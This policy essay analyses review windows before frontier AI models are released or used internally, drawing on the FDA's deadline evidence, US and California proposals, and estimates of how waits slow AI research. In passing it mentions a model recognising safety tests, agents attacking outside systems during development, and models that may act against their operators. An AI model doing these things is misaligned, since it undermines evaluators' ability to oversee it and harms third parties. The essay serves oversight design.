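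The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described a stricter request, that developers not share new models with UK AISI at all before release. A British review can still affect the launch if it starts late, but not if it starts after release. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to the Telegraph report that The Straits Times cited.

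Two full reviews would take 42 working days if done one after the other, or 21 if done at the same time. Even if the second agency reused the first one's prompts and tools and finished in half the time, consecutive reviews would still take about 32 working days, or more than six weeks.

Testing in turn is more reliable than testing simultaneously only if the second agency learns from the first. Otherwise, if each agency has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time in either arrangement. Agencies that test simultaneously can get some of the benefit of learning from each other by exchanging findings halfway through. Exchanging them earlier would save work but might lead both agencies to try the same methods and miss the same things.

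Parallel testing puts more strain on the developer, whose engineers have to answer two sets of questions in the same weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreed standards, which reduce the time spent negotiating terms, and a single liaison to coordinate the work. Agencies can also divide up the dangers they test for. For o3, the US institute tested cyber and biological abilities, while UK AISI's tests included cyber and chemical ones. Because both tested cyber abilities, the two governments could compare results. This kind of planning is harder when one agency doesn't know what the other is testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration still hadn't published the US framework it had finalised in August.

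The White House's security concern could justify a short head start. If American agencies got the model three days early, the British review would finish three days later instead of four weeks later. Securing government systems might take much longer, but officials shouldn't count that work as testing time.

### Work that can't go much faster

More computers don't speed up uplift studies, which depend on people and sometimes on living cells. An organiser can recruit volunteers and prepare the laboratory early, but the trial itself takes weeks or months.

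A new kind of ability is slow to test because the evaluator has no suitable test for it. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed on an earlier checkpoint that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised Apollo Research's tests. They could then have started sooner, but they would still have had to design new experiments.

If officials worry that an agent may behave differently after a month of continuous work, an evaluator has to watch one work for a month, because running thirty copies for a day would reveal nothing about the thirtieth day. To avoid delaying the review, the evaluator could start the long run on a checkpoint or let it continue during a limited release. METR set aside four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, for its study of agents inside four AI companies, which it didn't tie to any launch. It published the report in May.

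Disputes can also continue after the tests are finished. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but it reports significant uncertainty about the evidence among both its own researchers and Anthropic's. More test runs wouldn't have settled the question. In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at the company, then to executives, then to the board's safety committee. Even with prompt answers at each stage, this could take up most of a two-week window.

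### A 13-day version of the four-week review

With enough preparation, an evaluator could responsibly review one danger in 13 working days. As in the earlier schedule, the durations are invented.

| Step | Days in the full review | Days in the shorter one | Finished on day | Reason for the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 3 | 1 | 1 | The software already works with a checkpoint |
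| First automated runs | 2 | 2 | 3 | No saving |
| Expert probing | 5 | 3 | 4 | The experts have already questioned a checkpoint |
| Elicitation | 5 | 3 | 6 | Staff start from the best prompts and tools for the checkpoint |
| Final automated runs | 2 | 2 | 8 | No saving |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 10 | AI sorts the records, and people read the flagged ones and a sample |
| Developer's reply | 3 | 2 | 12 | The developer has seen the findings on the checkpoint |
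| Decision | 2 | 1 | 13 | Officials have read the safety case and fixed the pass mark |

If the review starts on a Monday, officials decide on the Wednesday of the third week instead of the Monday of the fifth. The evaluator's staff don't work less, because they spend several weeks on the checkpoint before the window opens.

A shorter review requires the developer to hand over the checkpoint and the safety case at least a month early, along with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The developer also has to stop changing the model on the first day of the review and list everything it changed since the checkpoint. The evaluator needs a measured error rate for its AI grader and tests, built beforehand, that the model can still fail. If any of this is missing, the full schedule is safer.

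The evaluator can use the first runs, which finish on day 3, to decide whether to continue with the short version. It should switch to the longer one if the model scores well above the checkpoint, recognises the tests much more often or does something the tests weren't designed to measure. The full-length elicitation, final runs, analysis, reply and decision then take another 16 working days, so officials decide on day 19, two days earlier than in the original schedule because the set-up was shorter. If a quarter of reviews had to switch, the average review would take 14.5 working days.

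A developer that plans to publish the weights should get the full review anyway. Saving eight working days doesn't justify risking a false clearance that nobody could reverse.

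## What deadlines did to drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since the 1990s, and is probably the best-measured case of a regulator doing so. Researchers agree that the deadlines changed the timing of the agency's approvals, but still disagree about whether its decisions became less safe.

### The bargain of 1992

In the 1950s, the FDA approved most new medicines within a few months, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). Reviews grew longer as the agency added checks after disasters such as thalidomide, which caused deformities in thousands of babies. By 1991, the average review took 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

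Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a bargain in which drug companies paid fees, the FDA used the money to hire staff, and companies and patients could expect faster decisions. The FDA had six months from the submission of an application to review a priority drug, meaning one that had no satisfactory alternative or significantly improved on existing treatments. It had 12 months for a standard drug, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997 (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008).

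The FDA was expected to meet these targets for nine applications in ten. It was not legally required to do so, but if it fell short it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 people in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although some of that growth may have come before the law.

By 2001, the average review time had fallen to 19 months. That was still longer than either target, probably in part because the FDA can meet a deadline by sending an application back to the company, then approve the drug in a later round of review. The law introduced deadlines and money for extra staff together, so the fall in review times doesn't show what deadlines alone would have achieved.

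### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two medical researchers published a study of these deadlines. In a larger study in 2012, he and three other political scientists examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008.

Researchers found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Once the law set deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The chance then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Approvals had no such peak before the law. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline.

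To find out whether this affected safety, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved earlier or later. Their sample was 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, and they adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new boxed warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

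An odds ratio of 3.27 means that if 10% of the other drugs later received a boxed warning, about 27% of the near-deadline drugs would. But the estimates are imprecise because few drugs received boxed warnings or were withdrawn. The study's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that FDA staff cut short the last stages of the review, when they write the label and consult outside advisers. Staff raised concerns about these stages in a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general. A hurried reviewer might approve the right drug but leave out a warning that would have changed how doctors used it. The study's own evidence for this explanation is weaker. The FDA consulted advisory committees less often once it had deadlines, but near-deadline approval was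 significantly associated with fewer consultations in only one of two statistical analyses.

The study is hard to interpret mainly because nobody assigned drugs to early or late approval at random. A drug with confusing trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it may also be more dangerous. The researchers matched similar drugs to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that matching can't remove it.

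### The FDA's reply and later studies

FDA officials disputed the 2008 study, and Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged the 2012 one in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported several clear errors in its data and said it had left out obvious confounding variables, or differences between the drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added variables, they found that the link between deadlines and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant.

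Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, then used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 were later withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings. They found no link between these outcomes and the timing of the review, and concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee such problems from the data they get. If so, more time with the same data wouldn't help reviewers foresee them.

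But this study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If half of the 219 drugs were near-deadline approvals and 40 of the 219 had a later problem, the study would miss a true odds ratio of 1.9 more than half the time.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017; abstract in katheride's *Hot Topics*) also found an effect of about that size. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent after near-deadline approvals as after other approvals (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The 123 events they analysed included official safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals.

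They also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later problems. Short reviews are therefore not necessarily careless. Staff may finish early because a case is simple rather than because they hurried a difficult one to meet a deadline.

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) partly avoided the problem of difficult drugs by studying surges in approvals before informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, which have no obvious connection with how hard a drug is to review. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths, although they were no more novel in their chemistry or function. The side effects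 were worse in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December and had more catching up to do.

Reports are an imperfect measure of side effects, since many side effects go unreported and popular drugs attract more reports. Still, this is fairly good evidence that hurried approval can do harm even when no law sets the date. Together, the studies make it more likely than not that rushing before a deadline reduces safety, but the effect is probably closer to twice as many later problems than to the 6.92 figure for withdrawals.

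None of this shows that the 1992 law did more harm than good. BioPharma Dive reported on a comparison of 748 drugs, which found that 21.2% of those approved before the law were later withdrawn or received boxed warnings, compared with 26.7% of those approved after it. The researchers couldn't establish that the law caused the difference, and regulators had also become better at detecting side effects. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings. Patients also benefited from getting useful drugs sooner. Carpenter told Occupational Health & Safety that the research team was not arguing for abandoning deadlines, though other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better.

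### Evidence from before the clock starts

By the time a drug company applies for approval, it has usually spent five to ten years testing the drug in people. Cohen and colleagues note that the application can run to 100,000 pages. The FDA then has ten months to examine that evidence, which is only about 8–14% of the combined time for human trials and review. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the main cost of this kind of regulation is the experiments, and that the agency's decision adds much less. The FDA also sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company.

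An AI regulator that does its own testing and receives the model at the start of the review window has to fit the experiments into that window too. In the 21-day schedule described earlier, only the last nine working days (the analysis, the developer's reply and the decision) resemble an FDA review. The other 12 are for connecting the model, improving prompts and tools, and running tests. Cutting the window by a third, to 14 days, while keeping the last nine would leave five days for that work, less than half the original time.

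An FDA reviewer in a hurry may read the trial data carelessly, but the data already exist and a colleague can check them later, whereas an AI evaluator who runs out of time may never run the test that would have revealed the danger.

A legislator could copy the FDA more closely by requiring most of the testing before the window opens, with the regulator watching. But a drug company tests the same molecule from the first trial to approval, while an AI developer may keep training its model until shortly before release, so someone would still have to test the final version. The regulator would also have to know about every test, because a developer that could run an evaluation privately ten times and submit only the most reassuring result would provide much weaker evidence than a registered drug trial.

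### Where frontier AI fits the drug model badly

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's testing rules work because the regulator can refuse approval, so a company that wants approval has to produce evidence the regulator will accept. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well over many years, since they will need approval for future products. This incentive should be at least as strong for an AI developer that releases several models a year.

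The FDA can use this power because of conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that developers and customers can alter with more training or new tools |
| Known companies | A sponsor registers each drug before trials | Leading developers are well known, but cheaper training could bring in many others |
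| Ways to measure harm | Familiar side effects and large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Clinics, funders and regulators know about trials | Developers can test in private |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors make unapproved medicines hard to sell widely | Large training runs may be visible to data centres, but small modifications probably aren't |
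| Supporting institutions | Medical professions and courts help to control use | Similar institutions are at an early stage |

Uncertainty about what counts as the product causes trouble even after approval. When ten thousand patients take the same molecule, doctors can pool their experience and detect a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand. This is harder with an AI model that thousands of companies have adapted in different ways, because a failure at one company may be weak evidence about the others. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator might want to approve the companies that deploy modified models as well as the original developer, but those companies often lack the expertise and inside information to test the models thoroughly.

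Carpenter and Ezell object that regulators may be unable to give a possible harm from an AI model a probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, or may fail to think of the harm at all. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so reviewers know how to look for it and how it is likely to harm the patient. Testing AI models for dangers is more like the stress tests that supervisors ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

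This objection is now weaker for cyber attacks, where a simulated network gives evaluators something like a trial result, than for loss of control.

The third problem is that an AI model can be dangerous before anyone approves it. A failed drug usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that someone will take and use it, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run it immediately. Harm can also occur without theft, as in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during development. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should also approve large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres where developers train and store models. A longer review before release would not reduce these earlier risks.

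Even so, Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but no general approval requirement. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works from 1962. Regulators learned what to ask for as statistics and clinical trials improved. Carpenter and Ezell recognise the weakness of this comparison, which is that a catastrophe while AI regulators are still learning might be very hard to recover from.

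### What an AI regulator can borrow

An AI regulator with a fixed deadline would probably face the same pressure as drug officials to hurry the final steps. Everyone can see that a decision is late, while a mistaken approval may take years to come to light. In the study by Downing, Shah and colleagues, among products that had a safety problem after approval, the median time from approval to the first one was 4.2 years.

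It could protect those steps by consulting outside experts halfway through the review and drafting any conditions on release before the last week. It could also publish how close each decision came to its deadline, so outsiders could see whether approvals were clustering near deadlines. For drugs, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over time, or holding some approvals from busy periods for a second review before final clearance. A second review seems especially sensible for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

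The lengths of the FDA's deadlines don't apply to AI evaluations, because reviewing a drug involves different work. The estimates of harm don't apply either, because a doubling of boxed warnings is almost no help in estimating how often a rushed evaluator would miss a dangerous capability.

An AI regulator also can't learn about its mistakes in the same way. At 20 reviews a year, it would need about 17 years to accumulate as many cases as the 2012 study's 337, and the early models would be obsolete long before then. It could learn much sooner by continuing to test a random sample of cleared models for another month. If the extra month often changed the verdict, the review window would be too short.

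The history of drug approval also suggests caution about approving a model on the promise of later tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up research. A regulator that approves a model on such a promise should require the tests within weeks and make continued approval depend on the results.

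## Writing the review window into law

A law that allows 30 days for testing a model must also specify what event starts the 30 days, what the developer must hold back during that time, and what happens if the evaluator hasn't finished by the end. These choices can matter more than the length of the window. Testing an early checkpoint for 30 days, after which the developer may release the model regardless of the findings, could easily give less protection than testing the final version for ten days with a firm hold on release.

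### The American order and its longer draft

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is nearly identical to the draft he declined to sign in May, except that it shortens the review window from up to 90 days to up to 30. Both the draft, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, and the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for a limited period "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

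SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the draft called for developers to give the government their models "at least 90 days" before release, but the draft's wording is "up to 90 days", which sets a maximum. Neither text sets a minimum, so a developer that gave the government three days would comply with both.

The draft's opponents reportedly included Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, while OpenAI supported it. According to Gizmodo, Sacks argued to Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory.

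The window ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which happens before general release. These partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so a longer window also delays the people defending banks and utilities. Holding back only the public release would avoid that delay.

The order has no rule for a review that runs late. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer couldn't use it to contest a slow review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

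### Other designs

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores. Developers would at first share their models for assessment voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective and robust, passing it would become mandatory.

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had. The framework would have to explain how the developer uses its test results when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it internally, so the company would still make both decisions. Because the audits would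 be scheduled by year rather than by release, a model could come out eleven months before the next audit.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

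Anthropic's June 2026 framework also included authority to block risky models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the framework's deadlines for other duties, such as a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

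Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month. It can use these powers without a fixed review before release.

In the table, a dash means that these sources give no rule.

| Design | Length | Start of the clock | What the developer holds back | If the evaluator is late |
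|---|---|---|---|---|
| May draft order | Up to 90 days | Counts back from planned release to trusted partners | Release to trusted partners, voluntarily | No rule |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Counts back from planned release to trusted partners | Release to trusted partners, voluntarily | No rule |
| Google DeepMind chief's plan | Up to 30 days | Counts back from release | Release, at first voluntarily | – |
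| FRONTIER Act's framework and audit rules | Yearly audits | The calendar | Whatever the developer's own framework requires | – |
| Senate negotiators' draft | – | – | Release, if the government blocks it | – |
| OpenAI's blueprint | – | – | Release | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | – | – | Release, if a court agrees to block it | The developer may release the model unless a court has blocked it |
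| EU powers | No fixed window | – | Market access, if the Commission restricts it | The model stays on the market |

### The unpublished White House framework

The June order left most of the details to a framework that agencies had to finish by 1 August. A White House official said the agencies met the deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August, officials presented the framework to selected companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration did not plan to publish the framework and still hadn't by 13 October. That day, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

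Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials sensibly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

During the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Axios doesn't specify whose employees. Limiting government staff would be an ordinary precaution against leaks. But if the rule covers the developer's staff, the framework also restricts internal use, which would hurt a company much more than a delayed launch and isn't mentioned in the order.

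The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Leaving a model alone is reasonable once thousands of people have it. But an open model needs a review before release more than a closed one does, because nobody can recall it afterward.

Secrecy also makes the decision to opt in difficult for companies outside the meeting, which, Semafor pointed out, could have to choose without having seen the rules. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework, Axios noted. The government could keep the tests secret and still publish the length of the review, the clock rule and the procedure for a late result without helping attackers.

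### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department's controls ended public access to both, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, puts the time off the market at twenty days.

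On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become ...", according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The same day, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. By 8 July, OpenAI had permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, so its limited release lasted about 12 days.

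Critics from different political camps reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in fact created an involuntary system of preapproval, and that both episodes confirmed this. The Center for American Progress called it a licensing system that was voluntary "in name only" and lacked explicit authority from Congress. It warned that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. Stratfor worried that the limits would slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

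There is also a case for what the government did. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable because fears about cyber attacks had already forced them to improvise twice. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favorable to the order itself, which would give the government a benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Any workable mandatory regime would need such a benchmark.

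The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the export controls and the order's clause on licensing. But the clause provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a later section leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law without breaching the order, though this doesn't settle whether export law allowed this particular use. Even so, a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would reasonably pay more attention to what happened to Anthropic than to the clause. Just Security argues more generally that companies often have self-interested reasons to accept voluntary rules.

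The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. That seems better than relying on improvised export controls. The law should also state when officials may still use export controls on a model under review. Otherwise they could use them to keep the model off the market past the statutory maximum.

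### Starting the clock

Counting a 30-day review window back from the planned release gives the developer a lot of control over the evaluator's time. Suppose the developer plans to release a model on 31 March and delivers it on 1 March, but provides the version that doesn't refuse requests only on 11 March. The evaluator then has 20 days for the most important tests. If the window starts only when delivery is complete, it runs until 10 April.

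The law needs to define a "complete" delivery, or the evaluator could delay a review by repeatedly asking for more documents. The definition could list the final weights, the version without refusals, the usual tools and the written safety case. The evaluator would have two working days to accept the delivery or name what was missing, after which the review clock would start automatically. The clock would stop if the developer failed to answer a question or withdrew access.

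The law must also identify the model precisely, since developers keep changing their models. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer file a hash of the model's weights with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the weights, so changing the weights changes the hash. The auditor can later check that the model the company uses matches the filed hash, without holding a copy of the model.

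Restarting the whole review whenever the fingerprint changed would be simple, but it would penalize a developer for fixing a fault the evaluator had found. In the 21-day schedule described earlier, a new checkpoint on day 10 moved the decision to day 28. A law could allow one replacement and add those seven working days, then restart the review for any further change.

The law should also count the review window in working days, as the EU's Code of Practice does in its example of 20 business days. A window of 30 calendar days that opened on Friday 18 December 2026 would close on 16 January. Excluding Christmas and New Year's Day, it would contain only 19 working days, but the schedule needs 21. Counting calendar days could therefore give developers a reason to submit models in December, even if they intended no harm.

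### Holding back release or internal use

All the designs in the table above apply mainly to release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that review at release comes too late for some dangers, such as theft, misuse by insiders and harm the model causes on its own inside the company. A hold on release might even free computing power for building the next model, since the held model has no customers to serve yet.

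Amodei's November 2026 proposals would let the government block any release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Separately, they would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposals at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

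Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It will not use a model for research on improving future models "for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier". The company decides when training has ended and which models advance the frontier, so outsiders will find the commitment hard to check. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise "lame". He imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, for which the waits would total only 84 days.

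annawang would hold back more. Staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90 as problems become harder to find in a short test. They could go on training it in the meantime. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it.

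| Design | Length | Start of the clock | What the company can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | End of training | Use the model to improve future frontier models |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | End of training | Use the model in research on improving future models |
| Checkpoint filing | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Filing of the fingerprint | Use the model internally, except for safety testing |
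| California's SB 27 | Blank in the bill as introduced | Last change to the weights | Use the model in frontier AI research |

Which hold is better depends on the danger. If officials fear that criminals will use the model to attack a utility, they should delay its public release, and a wait before internal research would barely help. Delaying release does little if they fear that AI research will outpace anyone's ability to check it. For a model that may act against its operators, internal use matters at least as much as release, because AI agents working inside a company may have access to its code and computers.

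A hold on release is much easier to police than a hold on internal use, because anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale. Checking whether a research team used the model on day 12 of the review window requires access to the company's internal records, so a hold on internal use needs inspectors or embedded evaluators who can read them.

A clear advantage of a fixed wait over a power to block is that nobody has to prove the model dangerous. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports giving the government a power to block but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A wait delays safe models as well as dangerous ones, so it burdens safe models more than a power to block would, but it takes effect without the company and the regulator having to agree on a test result.

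The two holds can run at the same time on the same version. If both last 30 days, the developer waits 30 days in total. One team of evaluators can test for both misuse and dangerous behaviour inside the company.

### How much a wait would slow AI research

Amodei has written that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much of that time his proposal would provide, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

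The delay is longer than a single wait because each generation of models arrives later and then starts helping with research later too. It is still short because researchers keep working during the wait, using the best model whose wait is already over, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

An invented example shows both effects. Suppose the work on each new model would take eight months with an old AI assistant, and each new model makes research twice as fast as the one before did. The company has just finished the first new model.

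| Work on | Without a wait | With a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 4 months | 5 months |
| Third model | 2 months | 3 months |
| Fourth model | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | 7 months | 10 months |

With the wait, the company uses the old assistant for the first two months of work on the second model and completes a quarter of the work. It finishes the rest in three months at double speed. Three two-month waits delay the fourth model by three months in total.

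For steadier progress, a rough approximation is

delay ≈ wait × ln(*s*)

where *s* is how many times faster research becomes between the start and the end of the period. If AI makes research ten times faster, ln(*s*) is about 2.3, so a 60-day wait causes a delay of about 138 days and a 14-day wait about 32. These are close to Gould and Bostock's figures, though their model is far more detailed. The formula tends to overstate the effect of long waits. Even so, a one-year delay would need a wait of about 159 days, well above Amodei's initial range.

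Lifland's own estimates for a 60- to 90-day wait are similar. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to significant jumps, a company could use a series of slightly better models and lose less time.

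Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks while its research continues. Using the same modelling, Lifland estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks that is a slight underestimate.

All of these figures depend on how the model represents research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to start from how much AI already speeds up software engineers. They extrapolate the extra speed, so if engineers now work twice as fast, three doublings of the extra speed would make them nine times as fast. They previously relied on METR's time horizons, but it was unclear what horizon would amount to automating the job.

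ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, questions another assumption, that AI will get better at judging which research is worthwhile as quickly as it gets better at work with measurable results. In ronbodkin's version, one part of that judgment improves at a sixth of the rate. AI that outperforms top experts then arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. By the simple formula, the wait might still cause a similar delay, provided that AI eventually speeds up research by the same factor. The date is therefore probably less certain than the effect of the wait.

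A 60-day window is fairly generous for testing, though clearly inadequate if the aim is to gain a year or two. It has about 42 weekdays, twice what the four-week schedule needs, and the evaluator would finish before the model had helped to build its successor.

### California's SB 27

In December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Under the bill, a company could sell a new model at once but would have to wait before using it in its own frontier research, which reverses the usual arrangement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) welcome the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*. They advised one of its sponsors on it, so they aren't neutral, but they list its weaknesses at length.

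The wait would begin with the last change to the model's weights. Until it ended, the developer could only train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. Each change would restart the wait, so a developer that updated its weights every week would have to keep a frozen copy for research. The bill also limits the share of computing power that a developer may spend on frontier AI research. Both rules would apply from 1 April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the share blank.

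The largest loophole is that the wait covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that threshold can probably already beat larger models old enough to have completed a wait of several months. If so, a company could do its research with the small model and hardly slow down. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

Allowing the developer to serve customers during the wait also creates a loophole. A start-up could use the new model for AI research on its first day, and the results might reach the developer. The rule would be stronger if it applied to the research, regardless of which company does it. For instance, it could bar the developer from using what customers' research produced during the wait, though this would be difficult to enforce.

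The bill's enforcement is weak. Independent checks of the companies' reports on their computing use would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits begin. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or an unspecified percentage of global revenue if that is greater. At $1 million a day, breaking a 60-day wait would cost $60 million, or 6% of the smallest research budget the rule covers. Whether the bill deters companies will therefore depend largely on the percentage of revenue.

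Lifland and colleagues hope the two limits together might gain about a year, though they call this quite optimistic. They also worry that the bill comes too late. One of them gives May 2027 as the middle estimate for fully automated AI research, a month after the limits would start.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

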